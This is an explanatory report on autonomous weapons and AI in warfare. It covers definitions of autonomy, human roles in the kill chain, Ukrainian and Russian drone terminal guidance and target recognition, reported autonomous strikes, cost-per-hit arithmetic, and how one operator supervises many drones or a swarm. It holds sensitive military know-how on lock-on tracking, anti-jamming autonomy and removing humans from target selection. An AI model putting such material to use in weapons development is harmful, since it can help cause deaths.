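# Autonomous weapons and general-purpose AI in military and police forces: first uses, growing autonomy and possible dominance

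## What autonomous weapons are and what general-purpose AI adds

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action. Warships have carried guns of this kind since the 1980s to shoot down incoming missiles. General-purpose AI is newer. It is software that can do many kinds of task, unlike a program trained for one. Its best-known form is the large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text and can write, summarise, plan and program. Armed forces are adopting both technologies, and police forces are adopting drones, robots and language models. The two technologies run on different hardware and do different jobs, though public debate often treats them as one.

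### Two definitions and one missile

The United States and the Red Cross define autonomous weapons differently. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) governs how the Pentagon develops and fields such weapons. Under this directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. The 2012 version used the term "human operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the current version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning has hardly changed.

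The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A commander who sends a weapon against the ten tanks on a certain road has therefore selected the targets, while one who sends it against any tank of a given model has left the selection to the weapon.

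The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) instead defines autonomous weapons by how their strikes are triggered. In its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a weapon is autonomous if, after a person activates it, it strikes when sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user cannot tell in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Such a weapon need not contain any AI. Under this definition, a weapon is not autonomous merely because it navigates automatically or "locks on" to a target that someone has already defined.

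The Pentagon and ICRC definitions seem to classify an anti-tank missile that locks on after launch differently. The crew learns of a column of tanks behind a ridge and fires the missile towards it. In flight, the missile's seeker switches on, scans the ground ahead and homes in on an object that looks like a tank, though the crew did not select that particular vehicle. The Pentagon classes such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided the crew uses tactics that maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the tanks they chose. Under the ICRC definition, the missile would seem to be autonomous, because a sensor reading and a general profile determine which vehicle it strikes. The ICRC does not discuss this missile by name, but it counts sensor-fused munitions, which also pick out vehicles after release, as autonomous. If the crew had locked the seeker on to one tank before firing, neither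 definition would make the weapon autonomous.

The American directive's test depends partly on what the crew intended and how carefully they aimed, while the ICRC's depends on what triggers the force. The two differ even more on mines, which the ICRC regards as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and the directive excludes. Any claim about how many autonomous weapons exist or when one was first used depends on which definition the speaker is using.

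The American distinction is also unclear in borderline cases. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a group of drones at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected, because the directive sets no limit of time or distance that would settle this. The chair of the United Nations talks on such weapons faced the same problem in September 2026, and explained that the people behind an attack must have determined the group themselves, and that a class of targets from which the system picks its own does not qualify.

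### The kill chain and the three human roles

Military planners divide an attack into steps, which they call the kill chain: find, identify, track, decide, strike, assess. If the target is a truck carrying ammunition, a radar or camera first finds an object on a road. Someone, or some program, identifies it as an enemy truck. Tracking keeps its position up to date as it moves. The decision to attack comes next, and the laws of war require a judgement about whether the truck is a lawful target and whether the strike would do excessive harm to civilians. After the weapon strikes, someone assesses whether it hit and whether a second attack is needed.

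A person can have one of three roles in such a chain. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person vetoes the attack. With a human out of the loop, no one takes part in the attack after launch. Just Security roughly matches the first role to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and the second to what the directive calls "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons.

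Whether a person is on the loop or out of it depends on the time available as much as on the weapon's design. A ship that detects a missile 6 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, has 20 seconds to respond. An operator with a stop button has a veto in principle, but may not have enough time to make a considered judgement. For that reason the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) places sentry guns, the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome air defence out of the loop, even though people can switch them off. Under the Pentagon's categories, the same weapons can count as supervised. Both descriptions are accurate, so a government that promises "human supervision" may be promising very little.

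A person's role can differ from one step of a weapon's operation to the next, because engineers automate the steps separately. In early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles until it dives on a target and explodes), a human pilot controlled most of the flight and chose the target. The pilot was out of the loop only for the final dive, which the guidance software could complete even after the data link failed.

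Armies can also change the operator's role without changing the machine. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", since the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each attack, which puts the operator in the loop. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says that people often remain involved because the hardware is not good enough to do without them, but sometimes only because of a choice in the software. An order or an update can reverse that choice, and an outside observer looking at the drone would see no difference.

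American policy does not forbid such a change. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a senior review for some weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in Pentagon policy.

Analysts also disagree about whether targeting software is part of the weapon. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, the former Pentagon officials Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn separate weapons from decision-support systems, the software that proposes targets, assessments or plans for a person to accept or reject. They argue that this software is not a weapon because a person decides whether to act on its proposal before the weapon is launched. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande disagree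 in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after a White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. They argue that if a program combines the sensor data, picks the target and assigns a missile to it, a definition that covers only the missile leaves out the software that makes the lethal choice.

The two positions lead to different conclusions only when no person reviews the proposals or the reviewer stops checking them. As long as someone really examines each proposal, Horowitz and Kahn better describe who is responsible. If approval becomes a formality, a missile that flies to fixed coordinates is part of an autonomous attack, however the missile itself is classified.

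### Automatic weapons before 2022

Inventors pursued self-guiding weapons long before modern AI. In 1916 John Hays Hammond Jr. built an "electric dog" that followed light, and he promised that the same principle would guide boats and torpedoes to their targets. In the Vietnam War the United States dropped bombs that steered themselves on to bridges people had already identified. In air defence, machines began to select the targets too. In the 1980s the Pentagon fielded the Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns, which can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) adds the Navy's Aegis combat system to the weapons that can, under defined conditions, engage targets without a person firing each shot.

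These systems follow simple rules and do not need to tell soldiers from civilians. Once a crew switches on the automatic mode, the radar detects objects, the computer works out their speed and direction, and the system fires at any that move like an incoming missile or shell.

Loitering anti-radar weapons applied the same idea to attack. The Israeli Harpy, from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters. According to Just Security, it was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's technical definition. Unlike a gun mounted on a ship, it travels to its target, and its user cannot know beforehand which transmitter it will hit.

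Such weapons caused little alarm for a long time because of the conditions in which they were usually used. The ICRC says that the targets are missiles, radars or warships, which are military by nature; that civilians are mostly absent or kept out by barriers; that many of the weapons stay in one place; and that a human operator watches almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines were the main exception, and governments eventually banned the anti-personnel kind by treaty. Automatic air defence has a good record against easy targets in cleared surroundings, but that is little evidence of how well a machine could identify a pickup truck in a town.

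An early use outside those conditions may have taken place in Libya's civil war in 2020. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use there of the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. According to Just Security's summary, Libyan government forces used the drone to identify supply convoys and retreating fighters and to attack them with no data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the weapon was fully autonomous. STM disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes from start to finish.

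The missing data link does not show whether the attack was autonomous. If an operator had marked a truck on the screen before the link dropped, the drone was finishing an attack that a person had chosen, which is not autonomous under either the American or the Red Cross definition. If the drone set out with instructions to attack anything of a certain shape, the attack was autonomous under both definitions. The public dispute leaves open which of these happened, so Libya is a possible but unconfirmed case of an autonomous attack on people.

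### The model on the drone and the model in the data centre

A drone that has to recognise a tank carries a small vision model, a program trained on labelled pictures to mark a few classes of object in a camera image. It does little else. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian companies deliberately train small models on small datasets because the models must run on cheap chips with limited computing power. The chip and its software, sometimes with a camera, form a compact module that fits many kinds of drone. The range at which these systems recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre on average in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. The enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys, so the models need a steady supply of new battlefield pictures. Small models can be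 retrained on them quickly.

A model's speed matters as much as its size. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres a second, or a kilometre in 36 seconds, and needs steering corrections several times a second. A small model on board can make these corrections without a radio link. A large model in a data centre typically takes seconds to answer, or minutes if it works through many intermediate steps. Its answer must then travel back over a link that the enemy may be jamming with radio interference.

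In exchange, the large model can do a wider range of tasks than a vision model trained to recognise tanks, which cannot read an intercepted message or compare plans for crossing a river. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI by its ability to perform a wide variety of tasks, and found that leading systems could write code and answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science. In February 2026 the leading systems still had trouble counting objects in an image and reasoning about physical space, both of which matter a good deal in the last seconds of a strike. Models have improved quickly since then, but the delay and the dependence on a link remain.

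Testing is another reason to keep large models out of munitions. Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that a weapon needs narrow, well-bounded functions. They say it is not yet clear what a language model on board would add today, and that including one would require much more testing to show that the weapon works. Bondar and Mande of CSIS look further ahead, to drones that receive only a goal and then plan the route, find the target and choose how to strike it, which a narrow recogniser could not do alone. They write that nobody has yet fielded a drone with all of these abilities, though Russia has come closest with its V2U.

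For now, the two kinds of AI have different roles in the kill chain. Small models take over tracking and the final approach to the target. General-purpose models suit staff work: sifting reports to find and identify targets, drafting plans and summarising the results of strikes. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for a further stage, in which AI systems would plan and carry out multi-step actions and offer commanders courses of action. If both developments continue, the person's remaining task will be to decide whether machines should carry out what machines have proposed.

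This raises four questions, of which evidence from actual use can answer the first two better than the last two:

- Which tasks do armies and police forces hand to machines first, and why those?
- How do the machines improve, both in skill and in obedience, meaning that they carry out an authorised person's instructions as that person meant them?
- Could a largely automated force reach uncontestable dominance, a strength so great that no rival state, coalition or population could resist it at a cost it would bear?
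- Would the commanders of such a force still control it?

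## How a drone strike is automated step by step

Small attack drones offer the best evidence on which tasks armies automate first. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is small and cheap, and its pilot flies it through its onboard camera. It often carries an explosive charge that goes off on impact. Ukrainian companies built more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, according to CSIS. Engineers have automated their flight in roughly reverse order, starting with the final dive and then the search for a target. They are now working on the flight out.

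### An attack flown by hand

The pilot launches the drone from behind the front, watches its camera feed and steers with two sticks. Unlike a consumer camera drone, an FPV drone does not steady itself, so the pilot must constantly correct its tilt, heading and power. The pilot follows landmarks to the target area, searches it, decides that a shape under the trees is an enemy truck, and dives the drone at it.

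The dive is the hardest part. Operators told CSIS that the signal can lag by two to three seconds. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 56 to 83 metres in that time, so the pilot sees the view from that far back. The drone needs 27 seconds to close the last 300 metres if the truck is driving away at 60 kilometres an hour, but only 7 seconds if the truck is driving towards it at the same speed.

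The link often fails altogether. A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the frequencies the drone uses, so the drone can no longer pick out the pilot's commands. Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and use larger sets to disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's jammers also frequently interfere with its own drones. Hills and buildings block radio signals too, and a drone is more likely to drop behind one as it descends. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control in the last few seconds of the flight, when corrections matter most.

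Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time. Even highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 percent.

### Locking on and tracking

Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target that someone has already chosen. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells it as an add-on module. The pilot still flies the drone out and finds a target, such as a truck, using an enlarged view on the screen. Once the truck is in that view, the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around it, and the computer takes over the controls. One algorithm follows the truck from one video frame to the next and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline.

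Products differ in detail, but the basic method of tracking is to compare each frame with the one before. The software stores the patch of the picture inside the square. When the next frame arrives, it searches nearby for the most similar patch and moves the square there. It then updates the stored copy, because the truck looks larger as the drone approaches. The distance from the square to the centre of the picture gives the steering error. In a picture 640 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees, a truck 64 pixels to the right of centre is about 11 degrees off course. The flight software turns the drone to reduce that angle, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

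This cycle works without any information about what the object is, so the pilot still chooses the target. The software follows whatever the pilot put in the square, even an ambulance or an inflatable dummy.

Another widely used system, the VGI-9, lets the pilot adjust the drone's course during the dive for as long as the link lasts, for example towards a tank's thinner armour. Without these adjustments, the drone will probably reach the tank but may not hit a weak point, so it may disable the tank without destroying it. The makers say the system can strike vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. It also has a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction when the signal is jammed, until it returns.

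Jamming explains why terminal guidance was automated first. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 7 to 11 seconds to cross the last 200 to 300 metres, where a portable jammer can cut its link to the pilot. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels 80 to 120 metres in that time, so a drone that merely held its course would miss. If the pilot locks on from outside the jammer's range, the drone no longer needs the link. Early systems could lock on from at most 300 metres, which left almost no margin, but locking on from a kilometre leaves at least 700 metres, or 25 seconds of flight, before the drone comes within range of the jammer. The task is also narrow enough for a cheap chip, and it leaves all decisions about the target to the pilot.

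In Ukraine's long-range drones, engineers also first automated the stretch where they expected to lose the link, but here it came early in the flight. These drones must cross a strip of Russian jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border. An onboard computer steers them along a planned route, often with more than 1,000 waypoints, by comparing sensor images with stored satellite and terrain data. People still fly most of the final approach of the Lyutyi, the drone reportedly behind up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries.

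Armies have other ways to counter jamming. Some drones switch between radio frequencies, and others relay the signal through a second aircraft. Both armies also fly FPV drones that trail a long optical fibre, which radio noise cannot affect, but the fibre adds weight and can snag or break. A guidance module needs no fibre and is smaller than a bar of soap.

### Recognising targets and finding the way

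Target recognition automates an earlier step. A small vision model on the drone finds and labels objects before a person has pointed to them, and the software then tracks them. The Ukrainian company ZIR trained its system to label infantry, artillery and several types of military vehicle, as well as civilian cars and minivans. CSIS reports that the system detects and locks on to targets from 1 kilometre away, can then operate by itself up to 3 kilometres away, and strikes within about 90 centimetres of the target.

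Recognising a target a kilometre away requires a better camera than piloting the drone does. In the 640-pixel picture described above, a 7-metre-long tank at that distance is only about two pixels wide. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide that covers 30 degrees, the same tank is about 25 pixels wide, so the software can make out some of its shape. Fog, darkness and camouflage reduce that detail, so the average recognition range in combat is only about 1 kilometre.

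Software that labels a figure as infantry based on appearance does not establish whether the soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, which can determine whether an attack is legal. As long as a pilot chooses the target from the marked objects, the software only helps the pilot see. If engineers connect the software directly to the terminal guidance, which may require no new hardware, it selects the target itself, and the drone becomes an autonomous weapon under both the American and the Red Cross definitions.

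Navigation is the last function to automate. A drone without satellite signals can estimate its movement by measuring how the ground shifts between camera frames. Small errors add up, and an error of 1 percent over 5 kilometres puts the drone 50 metres off, so designers also have it compare the view with stored maps. ZIR tested optical navigation on a three-mile flight in which the drone returned to its starting point without GPS. The company is combining the functions with ArduPilot, a free autopilot program, so that a soldier can upload a mission to find and attack targets within a given zone. The soldier would then decide only where and when to send the drone.

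Jamming also pushes armies towards this stage. Terminal guidance needs a working link until the pilot has seen the target. If a large jammer cuts the link several kilometres from the target, the pilot cannot find anything to lock on to. The army must then find another kind of link, give up the attack or let the software choose the target.

### What the reported hit rates measure

The CSIS study found that autonomous navigation, in which it includes terminal guidance, raises the hit rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. It also found that soldiers can learn the automated functions in 30 minutes to a day, while flying by hand takes many hours of practice. Both improvements occur because the software takes over the dive, the part that needs the most skill.

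CSIS gathered these figures in dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the hit rates, which makes a large improvement credible. But interviews are weaker evidence than a trial in which similar crews attack similar targets with and without the software. Manufacturers benefit from high figures, and crews may save their better drones for clear days and easy targets. "Hit" is also a loose term, because operators expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

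CSIS says the software makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, but the midpoints of its ranges, 15 percent without the software and 75 percent with it, imply a fivefold gain. Compared with highly skilled pilots, who hit 30 to 50 percent of the time, the gain is roughly twofold. The software therefore helps ordinary pilots most, which is especially useful to an army short of experienced ones.

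If a share *p* of drones hit, an army uses 1/*p* drones per hit on average, so the cost per hit is the price of one drone divided by *p*. The table uses an assumed price of $500 for the drone and adds $75 for the module, the midpoint of the $50–100 that The Fourth Law's module costs.

| Case | Price per drone | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot | $500 | 15% | 6.7 | about $3,300 |
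| Highly skilled pilot | $500 | 40% | 2.5 | $1,250 |
| Terminal guidance | $575 | 75% | 1.3 | about $770 |
| Terminal guidance, 30% of drones lost before lock-on | $575 | 52.5% | 1.9 | about $1,100 |

The last row assumes a lower hit rate because the interviews leave unclear whether the figure of 70–80 percent counts every drone launched or only those that got close enough to lock on. Even at that rate, a hit with guidance costs a third of what it costs an ordinary pilot. The comparison depends only slightly on the assumed drone price. At any price from $300 to $1,000, a hit by an ordinary pilot costs four to almost five times as much as one with guidance at 75 percent. With a $500 drone, the guidance module would pay for itself at any price below $2,000. These figures leave out the pilots' time and the extra drones needed to finish off a vehicle that the first hit only disabled.

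A commander may care more about making sure of a hit than about the average cost. If each drone hits or misses independently, ten drones with a 15 percent chance each give an 80 percent chance of at least one hit, while two drones with a 75 percent chance each give a 94 percent chance. But one jammer can defeat all ten, so the advantage of guidance may be larger than these figures suggest. CSIS reports a similar drop in the field, from eight or nine drones per target to one or two.

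### How widely both sides use the software

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Actual use was somewhat higher, because dozens of manufacturers were also fitting The Fourth Law's modules to their drones.

By 2026 both armies were using such software. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, described Ukrainian and Russian drones that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack on their own. In August, Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a later investigation by the same newspaper, reported that machine vision was in large-scale use only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen. Both sides were still testing software that chooses the target itself.

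Some Ukrainian sources describe wider Russian use. On 3 July the journalist Viktor Kostenko (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, reported a claim by a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" that Russia had begun mass use of an autonomous version of its Molniya attack drone around the city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials quoted by Meduza instead speak of Russian tests there since May. None of these reports gives the share of drones that carry either kind of software, so the extent of terminal guidance is unknown, although its spread is well documented.

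### The ten drones near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, that his drones had killed Russian soldiers without human direction. The test reportedly took place in mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, he said ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself. AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying the drones had no video feed or other connection to their operators.

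Accounts of the result vary. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two dead soldiers, while dev.ua reports several soldiers and a truck. According to *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026), Kokhanovskyy's side based its count on piloted drones that flew over the area later and found a couple of soldiers and one truck. Nobody watched the attacks as they happened, and it is hard to rule out from a later inspection that another weapon caused some of the damage.

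The only documented fact is that a named supplier told this story in public. The many articles about the test all rely on his account, so they do not independently confirm the killings, although some headlines say he "confirmed" them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the claim and is unlikely to do so. It adds that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video that could be used to check such a claim.

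Kokhanovskyy described something that Ukraine's rules prohibit, which a cautious businessman would be unlikely to invent. But he benefits from the publicity, because he wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step. His story is technically plausible, because Ukrainian companies were already working on the necessary functions. The CSIS study found no full autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield, but its interviewees may not have known about a one-off test, which his company says it has not repeated.

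If the story is true, soldiers sent machines to attack people whom no human had selected. Even so, the attack would be poor evidence that such machines work well. Ten drones seem to have hit two or three targets, far below the hit rate reported for pilots with terminal guidance, although several drones may have struck the same target. Kokhanovskyy said that everything found in the area would die, so the software did not have to tell soldiers from civilians in this test. The attack may not have been the first of its kind, depending on what happened in Libya in 2020.

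### The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a filling station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts consider these the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop.

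The deaths and their location are not in doubt. Reporters also photographed the wreckage of two other drones from the attack, each with a small Nvidia computer inside. From the photographs, Nvidia identified the computers as its Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. The company says it does not sell the module in Russia but cannot trace every unit that resellers pass on.

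The rest comes from Ukrainian officials and from specialists who examined the wreckage. According to Meduza's summary of their findings, the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. The computer's unencrypted memory held pictures of the terrain, to keep the drone on course, and code that showed which kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack. The specialists say they also examined the fatal drone, but its wreckage does not appear in the newspaper's report.

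The Nvidia module is weak evidence by itself, because the Vector, a reconnaissance drone that the German company Quantum Systems supplies to Ukraine, carries the same computer and has human operators. The missing antenna is better evidence, because it suggests that nobody was steering by radio at the end. But a drone without an antenna could also fly to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades. Only the code indicates that the software selected a target, and the public cannot check the Ukrainian experts' account of what it contained. Their account is detailed and fits the hardware that reporters saw, so it is probably right about the type of drone. It is less certain what the software did in the last seconds before the explosion.

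The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine, operators sent the drone to a particular filling station, where it was to find propane tanks by itself. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there, killing three people. Even on Ukraine's account, the drone did not select people as targets, whereas the drones near Chasiv Yar, if Kokhanovskyy is right, were targeting soldiers.

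Whether this strike was autonomous depends on which definition from the previous section is used, so a headline that calls the drone "fully autonomous" leaves out a disagreement. The strike was autonomous under the Red Cross definition, because the drone was to attack whatever matched a general picture of a propane tank. Under the American directive, one could argue that the operators selected the target when they chose the station, much as a crew selects a column of battle tanks before its missile picks one of them.

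Russia had probably used software to select targets before. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the V2U, a drone that lacks the parts an operator would need to control it. The V2U appears to select targets and fly in coordinated groups. That assessment, too, relies on Ukrainian analysis of captured drones and on observations of the drones' behavior in flight.

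Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems that select targets independently, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza had found no reports of deaths from those tests by late August. Fedorov's statement is hard to reconcile with the ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, unless the ban allows trials. It is stronger evidence that Ukraine has gone beyond terminal guidance than Kokhanovskyy's story is, because he had been responsible for the armed forces.

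## How one operator comes to command many machines

Software that flies the last kilometre of an attack makes a drone more likely to hit its target, but an army still needs a pilot for every drone in the air. To fly more drones than it has pilots, it must also automate the long stretches of a mission, so that one person can divide their attention among several drones.

### Why remote control saves lives but few people

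Ukraine has a strong reason to have one operator command many machines, because its army is short of soldiers. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that front-line units often had only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised soldiers, and some had 30 percent. In some sectors, at most 12 soldiers held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Analysts put the army's shortfall at 300,000 people. In many places, drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and drone-directed artillery have replaced the missing infantry.

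A remotely piloted machine takes a soldier's place in the most dangerous spot. If the enemy destroys it, the army loses equipment, and the operator can launch another from further back. But remote control moves people away from the trench more than it reduces their number, because each machine occupies its operator's full attention while it is moving. To keep ten drones in the air around the clock in eight-hour shifts, a unit needs 30 pilots, as well as people to repair the drones, charge the batteries and fit the explosives.

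According to a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, equipment such as sensors and radios changes every six to 12 weeks, and each update adds training for operators who are already working at a fast pace. The commentary argues that NATO countries cannot assume they have the people or the training capacity for one operator per machine. It recommends "one-to-many" control, in which an operator sets objectives for several machines and supervises them without flying any minute by minute.

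### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can supervise at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a formula that researchers had developed for ground robots:

**fan-out = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time it needs attention) + 1**

If a machine can run alone for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is 5 ÷ 1 + 1 = 6. While the operator helps one machine, the other five carry on, and by the time the operator has helped them, the first needs attention again. If each machine needs only ten seconds of attention, the fan-out is 300 ÷ 10 + 1 = 31. It is also 31 if each machine needs one minute of attention but can run alone for 30 minutes.

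Terminal guidance only slightly reduces the number of pilots needed. An FPV drone that flies 10 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour is in the air for 360 seconds. If software takes over for the last kilometre, the pilot is still busy for 324 of them. Dividing 360 by 324 gives a fan-out, the number of drones one pilot can handle, of 1.1. If software flew the whole route and the pilot spent only 30 seconds choosing a target, the fan-out would be 12. Most of the saving comes from automating navigation, which engineers have found harder than automating terminal guidance.

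### What the formula leaves out

An operator with 31 machines, each needing ten seconds of attention every 310 seconds, has no spare time. The operator can keep up only if the machines need help in strict rotation. In practice, several may need help at once, and all but one must wait.

A standard queueing model can estimate how long machines wait for the operator. Suppose each machine still runs alone for an average of five minutes and then needs an average of ten seconds of attention, but both times vary randomly. With 31 machines, each waits about 40 seconds on average before the operator gets to it, and three or four are waiting at any moment. An FPV drone flies more than a kilometre in 40 seconds. With 16 machines, the average wait drops to about 8 seconds. A commander who needs quick responses must therefore assign far fewer machines to each operator than the simple formula allows.

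Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the formula:

**fan-out = time alone ÷ (attention + waiting) + 1**

A delay in attending to machines reduces the fan-out, the number of machines one operator can control, by a larger proportion when each machine needs less attention. A wait of 30 seconds reduces it from 6 to 4.3 when each machine needs a minute of attention, but from 31 to 8.5 when each needs ten seconds.

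Delays come partly from queues and partly from operators failing to notice that a machine needs attention. To measure both effects, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Most of the participants had military or flying experience, and each used one of four versions of the software. The simplest version presented the schedule as a table of text. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

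Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of the waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones. Including the delays lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 percent for the most automated version of the software and by as much as 67 percent for the others. Another version warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version, but the experiment shows that software meant to reduce an operator's work can also distract the operator from the machines.

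One remedy is software that directs the operator to the machine that most needs help. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and Levine (2019) recorded which robot people chose to help when they oversaw only a few, and trained a model to predict that choice for larger groups. In a 12-person study, the model helped participants with a simulated navigation task. The operator of a large fleet would depend on such software to identify the problems that matter.

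The number of machines one operator can usefully command varies. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises an early study by Olson and Wood in which people sent simulated robots on a search, and the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Olson and Wood thought the limit depended heavily on the task, and the 2014 paper reports tasks with no such limit.

### How a swarm divides up its work

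Under fan-out, each machine is a separate demand on the operator. A swarm is a group of machines that exchange data to divide a task among themselves, so the operator can give one instruction to the whole group.

The software must first decide which machine goes where. Suppose drone A is 2 kilometres from a radar and 3 kilometres from a truck, while drone B is 3 kilometres from the radar and 6 kilometres from the truck. If A goes to the radar, its nearer target, B must fly 6 kilometres to the truck. If A goes to the truck and B to the radar, each flies 3 kilometres. The software compares such combinations, taking into account each drone's battery, sensors and weapons. If A crashes, the software repeats the comparison and sends B to the more important target.

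Detecting the loss of a drone is harder than replacing it. A drone that stops transmitting may have crashed, or it may still be flying towards its target with its link jammed. If the others replace it at once, two drones may attack the same target, but if they wait, the target may escape.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested these methods in mock towns on army training grounds. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The commander could select a building and order the swarm to survey it, without specifying which robots to use. A central program then chose nearby robots with suitable cameras, and the robots planned their own routes. When a drone's battery ran low, another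 could take over its task. Robots that a mock enemy had disabled went to a "medic" or back to the launch area to be revived, and could then rejoin the mission.

Sensors on the commander's body fed an algorithm that estimated workload every five seconds. It classed the commander as overloaded in 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can command 100 robots on such missions.

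That is an achievement, though the conditions were favourable. Both commanders had helped develop the system. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood in for enemies and civilians, so the robots did not have to recognise real people or vehicles. The designers assumed that the commander would have a reliable data link to the battlefield, although individual robots lost contact when they moved out of sight of the base station. Missions in the programme could also mix physical robots with simulated ones. Other people changed batteries during the mission and walked through the launch area with a device that revived disabled drones, so the trial showed that one person can direct 100 robots without establishing how many people an army needs to keep them running.

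### Groups of drones in combat

Reports of drone swarms in Ukraine often describe simpler mass attacks, in which each drone flies separately to preset coordinates. Drones form a swarm only if they adjust to one another, for example by taking over the target of one that has crashed. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the war's most overused words and notes that people routinely apply it to large Russian raids with Shahed long-range attack drones.

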